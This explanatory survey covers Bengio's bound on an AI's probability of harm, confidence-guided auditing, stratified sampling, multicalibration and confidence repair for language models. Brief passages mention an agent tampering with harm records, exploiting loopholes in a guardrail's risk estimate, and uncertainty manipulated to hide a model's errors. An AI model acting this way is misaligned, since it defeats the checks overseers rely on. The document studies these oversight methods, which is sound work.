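An agent that learns as it acts changes what it will observe next, so its data are not i.i.d. The second theorem covers this case. It uses the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. If

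$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never drops the true theory and never underestimates the harm, at any time or for any action.

In the table, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 keeps all three theories and gives an estimate of 80%. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 drops C, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, and the estimate falls to 5%.

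### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in 10,000 runs of a simple game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chooses among ten actions whose average rewards it has to learn. A reward above a certain level sets off an explosion that ends the game, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The agent considers 1,024 theories, one of them true, and computes the exact posterior over them.

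With a very small $\alpha$, the second guardrail blocked almevery action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the harm over the posterior, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The results therefore do not show that the cautious bound works better in practice than the average.

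Even in this small world, 95% assurance requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, because each theory starts with a prior of 1/1,024. At larger values, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. Small risks also add up, since a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

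### Objections to the bound

The most basic objection is that the guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned critique, argues that checking this is as hard as the safety problem the bound was meant to solve, and that the guarantee fails entirely if the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues mention a fallback for i.i.d. data, in which the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

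That fallback does not restore the bound on harm, because the divergence averages over all observations and rare harms hardly affect it. Suppose an action that makes up one observation in 1,000 does harm 1% of the time. One theory puts this risk at 0.01% and is right about everything else. Another theory gets the risk right but assigns a probability of 49% to a 50:50 event that is part of every observation. The first theory has the smaller divergence from the truth, 0.00004 against 0.0002, so the posterior concentrates on it and the guardrail underestimates the risk by a factor of 100.

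In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests making the list of theories very broad. It could include computer programs of any length, with higher priors for shorter ones. If the system also took in the scientific literature, it would miss only theories that humans have missed too. But a broad list weakens the guarantee. If the prior halves with each extra bit, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of roughly $2^{-1000}$, and $\alpha$ has to be even smaller.

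Data can push most false theories below even that level, but not those that predict the same observations as the true theory and differ from it only in what counts as harm. One example is the theory that harm is whatever the records show. As long as the records are accurate, no observation counts against it. Bengio and colleagues answer that a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both this theory and the true one, so it could still reject a first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

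A second objection is that nobody can compute a posterior over so many theories. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and expects more computing power to improve the estimate without more data. He considers a missing theory the most dangerous error. A network that gives a theory almost no probability will hardly ever generate it, so sampling from the network won't reveal that the theory is missing. He would use a second, more exploratory generator to look for such theories.

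An approximate guardrail is also vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Bengio and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

Finally, the bound may block too much, as it did in the game when $\alpha$ was small. Some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior to the agent, but they leave the problem open. Their game ends the episode when the guardrail rejects every action, but a hospital can't simply stop, because withholding treatment can also do harm.

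### Scientist AI

The guardrail is one part of Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could judge the actions of a separate agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a posterior over causal hypotheses and describes the whole design. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop Scientist AI.

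The guardrail is still far from a working safeguard. Besides the difficulties above, its designers have not yet found a way to turn a plain-language description of harm into something the theories can assign a probability to. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which cites writing from as late as October 2025, calls the bound a first step and considers these problems solvable in principle.

According to the critique, the claim that the system has no goals faces a harder problem. It quotes the 2025 proposal as conceding that the system "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software that developers build around a model. Someone could add it even if every theorem about training holds, so this part of the protection depends on rules for the people who deploy the system.

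## Using confidence to decide what auditors check

Unlike a guardrail, which must judge an action before its outcome is known, an auditor can check whether finished outputs are right. But each check takes a person's time, so most outputs go unchecked. If errors are concentrated where the model's confidence is low, the auditor can use confidence to choose which outputs to check. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes collecting labels where the model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident.

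Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that developers should communicate a model's uncertainty as well as explain its answers, because an explanation does not show whether the model had enough information to answer. Their example is a breast cancer diagnosis model used by doctors, patients and a board that reviews doctors' decisions across many hospitals. They say a model with poorly calibrated uncertainty cannot be transparent, because its estimates are false information. That is true for a patient who reads the number, but too strong for a review board that only wants to know which decisions to examine first.

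An auditor can use confidence to send doubtful outputs to people, to estimate the error rate from a sample, or to estimate accuracy without checking any outputs. The first two uses depend on how well confidence ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, and only the third depends on calibration.

Suppose a model is confident about 8,000 of its 10,000 outputs and doubtful about the other 2,000. If 2% of the confident outputs and 30% of the doubtful ones are wrong, there are 760 errors in all, an error rate of 7.6%. An auditor who checks only doubtful outputs finds about 30 errors per 100 checks, while one who picks outputs at random finds seven or eight. Recalibrating the confidence would not change either rate.

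### Abstention and the risk–coverage curve

A model that can abstain gives an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and sends every other case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its risk. A risk–coverage curve shows how the risk changes as the threshold moves. In the example, the risk is 7.6% at full coverage and 2% at 80% coverage.

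A perfect ranking would put all 9,240 right outputs ahead of the 760 wrong ones. The risk would then be zero up to a coverage $c$ of 92.4%, and above that

$$1 - \frac{0.924}{c}.$$

If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the risk would be 7.6% at every coverage.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the gap between a model's actual accuracy-coverage curve and the perfect one to randomness in the outcomes, the limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. A correction that keeps the order of the confidence scores cannot reduce ranking errors, because the most confident 80% of answers stay the same. Histogram binning can increase ranking errors, because it erases the order within each bin.

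Their tests on CIFAR-100 support this. Temperature scaling, which can reorder answers slightly, improved the ECE of all three networks but left the distance to the perfect curve largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance most, because averaging reorders the answers. A developer can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. If it predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, the ranking can still improve.

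*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a small example in which a language model got 62 of 100 items right. A simple classifier scored each answer using signals such as the agreement among several attempts. Of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 47 were right, so a user could have accepted those and sent the rest to a person or a larger model. The scores did not rank the remaining answers correctly, as only six of the next 25 were right, compared with nine of the last 25. The classifier was trained and tested on the same 100 labels, so the result needs to be confirmed on new items.

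Abstention does need accurate confidence estimates if someone takes the threshold at face value. Bhatt and colleagues describe a system that consults a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time on cases it has right, while an overconfident one causes patients to get unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they need. The hospital can avoid relying on the accuracy of the estimates by using labelled cases to choose the threshold, for instance the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong.

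Such a threshold holds only for the prompt wording it was set with. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used differently worded but equivalent prompts to ask two models for their confidence in the same answers. At a threshold of 0.8, changing the wording reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject. Distribution shift is a larger danger. In the tests by Rabanser and Papernot, which included cancer images from a different hospital, abstention became worse at picking out the easy cases as the shift grew.

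### Estimating the error rate from a stratified sample

To estimate the error rate, the auditor needs a sample that represents all the outputs. With 400 checks picked at random from the 10,000 outputs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.076 \times 0.924}{400}} \approx 1.32 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A stratified sample does better. The auditor divides the outputs into groups by confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and weights each group's error rate $\hat e_j$ by its share $\pi_j$ of all the outputs:

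$$\hat e = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat e_j.$$

The best division of the checks, known as Neyman allocation, makes each group's number of checks proportional to

$$\pi_j\sqrt{e_j(1-e_j)}.$$

Multiplying each group's share by its standard deviation gives 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 for the confident group and 0.2 × 0.458 = 0.092 for the doubtful one, so the confident group gets 220 checks and the doubtful one gets 180. The standard error falls to 1.02 percentage points. A plain random sample would need about 680 checks to match that.

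To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all outputs. The auditor would find about four errors among the 220 confident outputs and 54 among the 180 doubtful ones. Pooling them gives 58 errors in 400 checks, or 14.5%, almost twice the true rate. Weighting gives 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 7.5%.

This method does not require calibrated confidence. Auditors use the confidence only to sort outputs into groups, and a random sample from a group gives an unbiased estimate of that group's error rate, whatever that rate is. If the model's confidence is wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased.

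Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested this on recent language models in October (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). Ten models answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and eight models answered 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. Each model stated a probability from 1 to 100% that its answer was right. The researchers knew all the correct answers, so they could simulate an auditor who sees only some of them. They divided the models' answers into up to five confidence bands and repeated each simulated audit 5,000 times.

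GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The table gives the typical error of the estimate after 200 checks.

| Division of the 200 checks | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equally among the confidence bands | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 2.46 points |
| Neyman allocation, using the true accuracy of each band | 2.41 points |

Dividing the checks equally among the bands did badly because most answers were in one or two bands, so the auditor used too many checks on the small ones. Neyman allocation requires each band's accuracy, which no real auditor knows in advance, although ten trial checks per band can provide a rough estimate. Here Neyman allocation hardly improved on proportional division, which doesn't require those accuracies.

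Using confidence saved a modest number of checks compared with plain random sampling. Choi and colleagues compare the divisions only with one another, but a random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the proportional audit was about as precise as 250 random checks. Using confidence saves more checks when it separates the outputs as sharply as in the 10,000-output example.

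The estimates were almost free of bias even though most of the models were badly calibrated. On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on the text questions, had an ECE of 0.108 on the image questions. Its average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap for any model was 59.6 points.

The same study considers a cheaper checker, a second language model that judges whether each answer is right. The judge makes mistakes, so the auditor has to correct for them. If it accepts a share $s$ of right answers, a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones and a share $q$ of all answers, the accuracy is

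$$\frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. If it accepted 60% of a model's answers, that model's accuracy would be about 45%. But people have to label answers to measure $s$ and $\alpha$, and errors in these figures affect the accuracy estimate more when the two are close together. Only six of 56 model-judge pairs needed fewer human labels than a random audit on the text questions, and none did on the image questions.

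### Errors made with high confidence

Auditors who use confidence to choose what to check can miss confident errors. In the 10,000-output example, an auditor who checked only the 2,000 doubtful outputs would find 600 of the 760 errors and miss the 160 in the confident group.

Meyer and colleagues asked two models the same 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers. The other made eight errors and repeated two of them every time. An auditor who used agreement between answers to choose what to check would have missed these six errors. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These figures are all rough because they rest on only 17 errors.

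Auditors can fix this by checking the confident group too. In the stratified audit, that group gets 220 of the 400 checks, more than the doubtful group, because it is so large. Random checks also find errors whatever their cause. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors while its accuracy stays high. A random sample of confident outputs would still contain these errors at their true rate.

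Poor confidence does have a price, though. Zrnic and Candès let every output have its own chance $\pi_i$ of a check. If $f_i$ is the predicted probability that output $i$ is wrong, $y_i$ is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if not, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the auditor checks it and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(f_i + (y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\Bigr).$$

The estimate starts from the predictions and corrects them using the checked outputs. Dividing by $\pi_i$ keeps it unbiased, but gives great weight to unexpected results among outputs the auditor rarely checks. If the auditor checks 220 of 8,000 confident outputs, each error found among them represents about 36 errors. If such errors are more common than the confidence implies, a few more or fewer of them in the sample can change the estimate substantially.

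Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, ran into this problem with survey data. They estimated the approval rate of a presidential candidate with the help of a model that they had trained on a small dataset. Choosing whom to survey by the model's uncertainty gave a noisier estimate than choosing at random. Their remedy mixes the two plans,

$$(1-\rho)\,\pi_i + \rho\,\pi^{\text{uniform}},$$

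and picks the $\rho$ that makes the expected noise smallest, with an allowance for mistakes in predicting where the errors are. With enough data and a good estimate of the best $\rho$, the mixture is at least as precise as either plan. In the survey it beat both.

The next table applies several plans to the 10,000 outputs. In the last column the confidence is useless, and both groups have an error rate of 7.6%.

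| Checks on confident and doubtful outputs | Standard error, informative confidence | Standard error, useless confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 220 and 180 | 1.02 points | 1.48 points |
| 270 and 130 (halfway) | 1.05 points | 1.37 points |
| 320 and 80 (proportional) | 1.20 points | 1.32 points |
| 400 at random from all outputs | 1.32 points | 1.32 points |

The halfway plan keeps about nine tenths of the gain and avoids about two thirds of the loss. An auditor who knows nothing about how reliable the confidence estimates are can choose the proportional plan, which is rarely worse than random sampling.

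### Accuracy estimates without labels

If confidence is calibrated, meaning that each answer's confidence is the chance that it is right, an auditor could estimate a model's accuracy from its average confidence without checking any answers. On the image questions above, this estimate would have been 10 points too high for Claude Sonnet 5 and 60 points too high for another model. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which combines the answers of several language models with a statistical rule, reports an average confidence of 99.1% and an accuracy of 76.9%.

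For estimating accuracy, only the average confidence has to be right, but whether errors in opposite directions cancel depends on the mix of cases. They nearly canceled in the 200 answers described at the start. In a new batch containing only answers with 0.9 confidence, the estimated accuracy would be 90% and the actual accuracy 80%. The average stays right from one batch to the next only if every confidence level is right.

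In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) measured how much calibration improves the use of a model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. On pictures that differed from the ImageNet training photographs, such as sketches of the same objects, the estimate was off by 18.1 points on average. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs reduced this error to 6.0 points.

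Their own method replaces average confidence with the share of cases above a confidence threshold. If a model gets 80% of the labelled cases right, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of the labelled cases exceed, say 0.7. If 65% of the new cases exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 65%. This reduced the error to 2.2 percentage points. The method assumes only that the share of cases above this one threshold still matches the model's accuracy on new data. When the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, its predictions were off by 10 to 20 points.

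Every method needs such an assumption. Suppose a scan shows a shadow in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, and a model diagnoses the disease whenever it sees a shadow. At the first hospital, 20% of patients have the disease, so 24% of scans show a shadow and the model is right 88% of the time. At a second hospital, 66% of scans show a shadow. If patients with the same scan result are as likely to have the disease as at the first hospital, the model's accuracy is 76%. If instead the disease is simply more common there, affecting 80% of patients, the accuracy is 82%. The unlabelled scans look the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues prove the general result, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimates still commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

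Overall accuracy may also be the wrong thing to estimate. If 5% of scans show a tumor, a model that never reports one is 95% accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. A single temperature can correct the average confidence while leaving it wrong for each class. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately, so it can also estimate sensitivity, the share of real tumors that the model finds. It reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods in real-world classification tasks.

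### The auditor's own uncertainty

An audit result is also an estimate, and a pass or fail verdict doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose a contract limits the error rate of the model with 10,000 outputs to 5.5%. If both samples give an estimate of 7.6%, the 95% interval is 5.0% to 10.2% for 400 random checks and 5.6% to 9.6% for the stratified checks. Only the stratified audit shows that the model exceeds the limit, because its entire interval is above 5.5%.

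Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, want auditors to monitor the risk that a deployed system breaks its limits, because its users and data keep changing and correct labels may come late or never. However, the limits cannot be derived from statistics. The paper describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts. Journalists at ProPublica found that its false alarm rates differed by race, and the developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups.

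Some auditors pay for queries to the model instead of for labels. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measure the difference in a model's AUROC between two groups of people. They train two imitations of the model that are consistent with the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible difference and one with the smallest. The model's true difference should lie between these two values. They then query the model on the inputs where the imitations disagree most, which narrows the interval quickly.

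Their method needed 144 queries to a hate-speech detector to get within 0.02 of the true difference, while a stratified sample needed 5,956. The researchers had deliberately made that detector heavily biased. With GPT-4.1-mini, which had a smaller natural bias in judging people's professions from biographies, their method needed 340 queries and the stratified sample needed 1,748. At a looser tolerance of 0.05, those numbers fell to 148 and 212. The interval is trustworthy only if the imitations can resemble the real model, and the auditor must already know the correct labels.

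Many auditors look at their results as they go, probe where the model seems weak and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary statistical tests are invalid when used this way, because someone who repeats a test after every case and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject a true claim. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to solve this problem.

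An auditor can test the claim that a model is right at least 83% of the time in every sizable group of cases by betting against it. The auditor starts with $1 and, before each check, chooses a group and bets that the true rate there is only 63%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18, and a right one by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If the claim is true, the money does not grow on average, whatever the auditor chooses to check next. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who reaches $20 can reject the claim at the usual 5% level. Six wrong answers in ten checks would be enough, since they would turn $1 into about $35.

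One test of the method used a language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, with agreement ranging from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor retrained a small ensemble after every check and chose the next check where the ensemble predicted low accuracy or its predictions were uncertain. It soon concentrated on the weak categories, although it was not told which they were. In simulations, an auditor that was told the weak spot at the start needed only 15 to 25 checks.

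A pass is harder to interpret. In those simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a serious weakness, because they seldom sampled the cases that would have revealed it. A pass certifies the whole model only if the auditor's strategy is guaranteed to find any weakness eventually. An adaptive auditor also seeks out hard cases, so its results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. That estimate still requires random checks in every confidence group.

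## Auditing the confidence itself

Suppose a model gives 1,000 legal answers a confidence of 0.7, and 700 of them are right. An auditor who groups answers only by confidence will find nothing wrong, even if the model is right on 90% of the 500 answers about contracts and only 50% of the 500 about tax.

This matters to anyone who acts on the stated confidence. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a human check a loss of 0.4. A user who trusts the 0.7 accepts all 1,000 answers and loses 300. With confidences of 0.9 for contracts and 0.5 for tax, the same user would accept the contract answers, losing 50, and check the tax answers, losing 200, for a total of 250.

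### Calibration within many groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. Write $p^*$ for the true probability of each case. For every group $S$ and every confidence level $v$, multicalibration with tolerance $\alpha$ requires

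$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^* \mid \text{case in } S,\ \text{confidence} = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

with an exception for at most a share $\alpha$ of each group. The legal model has a gap of 0.2 on both topics, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.1.

The groups can overlap, and they can be much narrower than topics or legally protected categories. One natural collection contains every group defined by the values of four attributes. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million such groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were motivated by fairness. A lender could assign every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate could be right on average, but the lender would still turn away everyone there who would have repaid.

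No model could meet the standard for every possible group. The group of answers that turned out to be wrong has an accuracy of zero, whatever confidence the model gave them. The definition therefore covers only groups that a simple computation can identify from the data before the outcome is known.

Multicalibration also differs from equal error rates, another common standard of fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts rain with a probability of 0.8 on ten days in one city and 0.2 on ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both. Yet the forecast on dry days was always 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second, so the first city had more false alarms. No forecaster can satisfy both standards except in special cases, and this conflict is behind the COMPAS dispute.

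### Searching for gaps and correcting them

The method for achieving multicalibration alternates between auditing and repair.

1. Start with any model, even one that gives every case a probability of ½.
2. An auditor searches the collection for a group and a confidence level at which the average outcome differs from the confidence by more than the tolerance.
3. The developer shifts the confidence of those cases by the size of the gap.
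4. The auditor searches again, and the process stops when no such gap remains.

The legal model needs only two corrections, from 0.7 to 0.9 for contracts and from 0.7 to 0.5 for tax. When groups overlap, correcting one can miscalibrate another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever stops.

It stops because every correction brings the model closer to the truth. Suppose the corrected cases make up a share $w$ of all cases, and their confidence $v$ is off by $d$ on average. Their mean squared distance from the true probabilities is

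$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^* - v)^2\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(p^*) + d^2.$$

Shifting the confidence by $d$ removes the last term, so the distance averaged over all cases falls by $w d^2$. The average distance can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. In the legal example, each correction lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

The limit on corrections is easiest to calculate for multi-accuracy, a weaker standard that requires only the average confidence in each group to be right. A model that starts at ½ everywhere has a mean squared distance of at most 0.25. If every group contains at least 10% of the cases and the auditor reports only gaps above 0.1, each correction reduces that distance by at least 0.001, so there can be at most 250 corrections. Full multicalibration can take many more, because each correction covers only the part of a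 group at one confidence level.

The same argument shows why multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can apply it to any finished model without raising the squared error by more than a small multiple of the tolerance. If the corrections change the predictions a lot, the error must have fallen.

Labelled data are a harder constraint. The auditor searches the same labelled cases repeatedly, and each correction affects where the auditor looks next, so some of the gaps found may exist only in that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by adding noise to the measured gaps, a technique from research on data privacy. In their bound, squaring the number of groups doubles the number of labels needed, but halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about 45.

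### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Another way to audit a model is to simulate outcomes from its probabilities and compare them with real ones. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical board that audits a program's estimates of five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome that is either real or simulated. If the program gives a patient a 70% chance of survival, the simulated outcome is "survived" 70% of the time. The program passes if the board cannot tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated.

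Write $A$ for a test that accepts or rejects a case $x$ with an outcome, $y$ for the real outcome and $\tilde y$ for the simulated one. The model is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test in the class satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x, y) \text{ accepts}] - \Pr[A(x, \tilde y) \text{ accepts}]\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

In the legal example, a test that accepts every right answer accepts 70% of both the real and the simulated outcomes. A test that accepts only right answers about contracts accepts 45% of the real outcomes but 35% of the simulated ones, so it detects the model's miscalibration.

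How much a pass means depends on what the auditor can use.

| What the auditor has | What the model needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Cases and outcomes | Multi-accuracy |
| The model's prediction for each case as well | Multicalibration |
| Answers to any query the auditor sends the model | A stricter standard, sometimes out of reach for any efficient model |
| The model's code | The strictest standard of the four |

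Queries help because an auditor can use the model's answers on easier cases to check its answers on harder ones. Suppose the right prediction depends on a count that is slow to compute for large cases, but follows quickly from the counts for slightly smaller ones. An auditor who can't compute the large count directly can ask the model for the smaller counts, combine them and compare the result with the outcome. Dwork and colleagues use a chain of such tests to prove that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, a model can pass some sets of quick tests only if it takes far longer to run than the tests do.

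"Outcome Indistinguishability" concludes that auditors of risk scores, such as those American courts use, should at least be able to query the model. The proof uses prediction tasks built from hard mathematical problems. It shows that queries can reveal errors that past predictions can't, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with an ordinary risk score.

A model that passes can still be wrong about every case. In the earlier X-ray example, a model that gives every bone a 50% chance of needing a cast passes even if half the bones need one and half do not, as long as no efficient test can tell the two groups apart.

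### Auditing is as hard as learning

An auditor who searches for a group with a gap is solving a problem called agnostic learning. The learner receives labelled cases and a class of rules, and has to find a rule that agrees with the labels better than chance if the class contains one, without assuming that any rule is perfect.

An audit can be turned into a learning problem by labeling each case with its outcome (1 or 0) minus its confidence. In the legal example, these labels average +0.2 for contracts and −0.2 for tax, so a learner that can use the topic will find the gap. A learning problem can also be turned into an audit. If a model assigns confidence ½ to every case, any group in which an auditor finds a gap provides a rule for predicting the outcomes better than chance.

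Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that achieving multicalibration is as hard as a weak form of agnostic learning for the same groups. Agnostic learning is known to be hard for rich collections of groups. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any general method must grow as some power of the number of groups, so in practice auditors search smaller collections or use methods without guarantees.

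A failed audit is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If an auditor finds a group with a gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, anyone can confirm it by labelling new cases from that group. A passed audit shows only that the auditor found no gap with this class of tests and this much data, so one may still exist.

The choice of tests can determine whether a finite sample is enough for an audit. In their work on calibration for decision making, Gopalan and colleagues consider an auditor who measures how much a user could gain by adjusting the confidence before acting on it. A finite sample is enough if the adjustments must preserve the order of the confidence scores, but no finite sample is enough if the user may choose any adjustment that changes gradually with the confidence. This is surprising because the same restriction to gradual changes makes smooth calibration error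 easy to estimate.

Auditing gets harder still when a model assigns probabilities to many labels. The usual shortcut is to check each label separately, but a model can pass that check and still be wrong about combinations of labels. Suppose an image classifier makes these four pairs of predictions equally often.

| Predicted cat, dog | True cat, dog | Predicted "cat or dog" | True "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
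| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.2, cats appear 20% of the time, and when it assigns 0.4, they appear 40% of the time. The same is true of dogs, but every prediction for "cat or dog" is off by 0.2.

Checking the full list of probabilities would catch this, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that the check requires a number of samples exponential in the number of labels. An auditor learns little about a list of probabilities until it appears twice. If a model uses a trillion different lists equally often, the auditor needs about a million samples to see the first repeat.

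The paper offers a compromise that covers every set of labels, such as "any animal", but uses only tests that change gradually with the predicted probability. For a fixed tolerance, the audit's running time grows as a power of the number of labels. The exponent rises as the tolerance shrinks, so precise audits remain slow.

### Errors that recalibration cannot reach

Three papers from October 2026 apply these ideas to language models. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar et al., 2026) starts with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours, and anyone who looked at the answers could predict which ones were wrong.

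Recalibration, as explained earlier, can reduce only the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration. They divide the rest into chance and information that the score hides:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{N}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{hidden by the score}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy at that confidence})^2\bigr]}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

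If the model had originally reported a confidence of 0.9, lowering it to 0.8 would improve the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from hidden information, because these errors are not at all random.

Dey and colleagues treat repairing a confidence score, deciding whether to use the repair and auditing the result as separate tasks. Their repair is for a model that is given a new kind of question that has no labels yet. They train a probe on labelled questions of the old kind, run it on unlabelled questions of the new kind, and use isotonic regression to fit the model's confidence to the probe's predictions. The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors average out at each confidence level. If its predictions are always 0.08 too high, the repaired scores will be too, however many questions they use.

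The repair lowered the mean squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with isotonic regression on the old labels, in tests on six changes of difficulty, task or subject with two models of about 3 billion weights each. The probe's own predictions did better in all six. A developer who can run the probe on every answer has little reason to compress its output back into the old score.

They decide whether to adopt a repair by betting against the claim that it is no better than the original, much as Zhou and colleagues' auditor bet against a claimed accuracy. In 47,400 replayed comparisons, they adopted a better score 43% of the time with this test and 15% with a standard statistical bound.

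Their audit looks for errors that similar answers share. Call the outcome minus the confidence the residual. The auditor takes pairs of answers to different questions, multiplies their residuals, weights each product by how similar the answers are, and averages. In the minutes-and-hours example, the residuals are −0.8 for the confused answers and +0.2 for the rest. If every pair has the same weight, the average is zero. If only pairs of the same type count, it is

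$$0.2^2 \times 0.64 + 0.8^2 \times 0.04 \approx 0.05,$$

and the pattern is visible. The auditor leaves out pairs of answers to the same question because they often share mistakes by chance, which would cause false alarms.

In seven simulations with no error to find, the audit raised a false alarm 4.9% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. A version that learned its own measure of similarity raised one 6.3% of the time. The measure of similarity determines which errors the audit can find. Dey and colleagues prove that passing the audit does not guarantee that the remaining error is small.

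A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one test on mathematics problems, reviewing an answer carried a loss of 0.10 and accepting a wrong one a loss of 1, so the rule was to accept answers with confidence of at least 0.9. The repair lowered one model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

### Groups based on a model's reasoning

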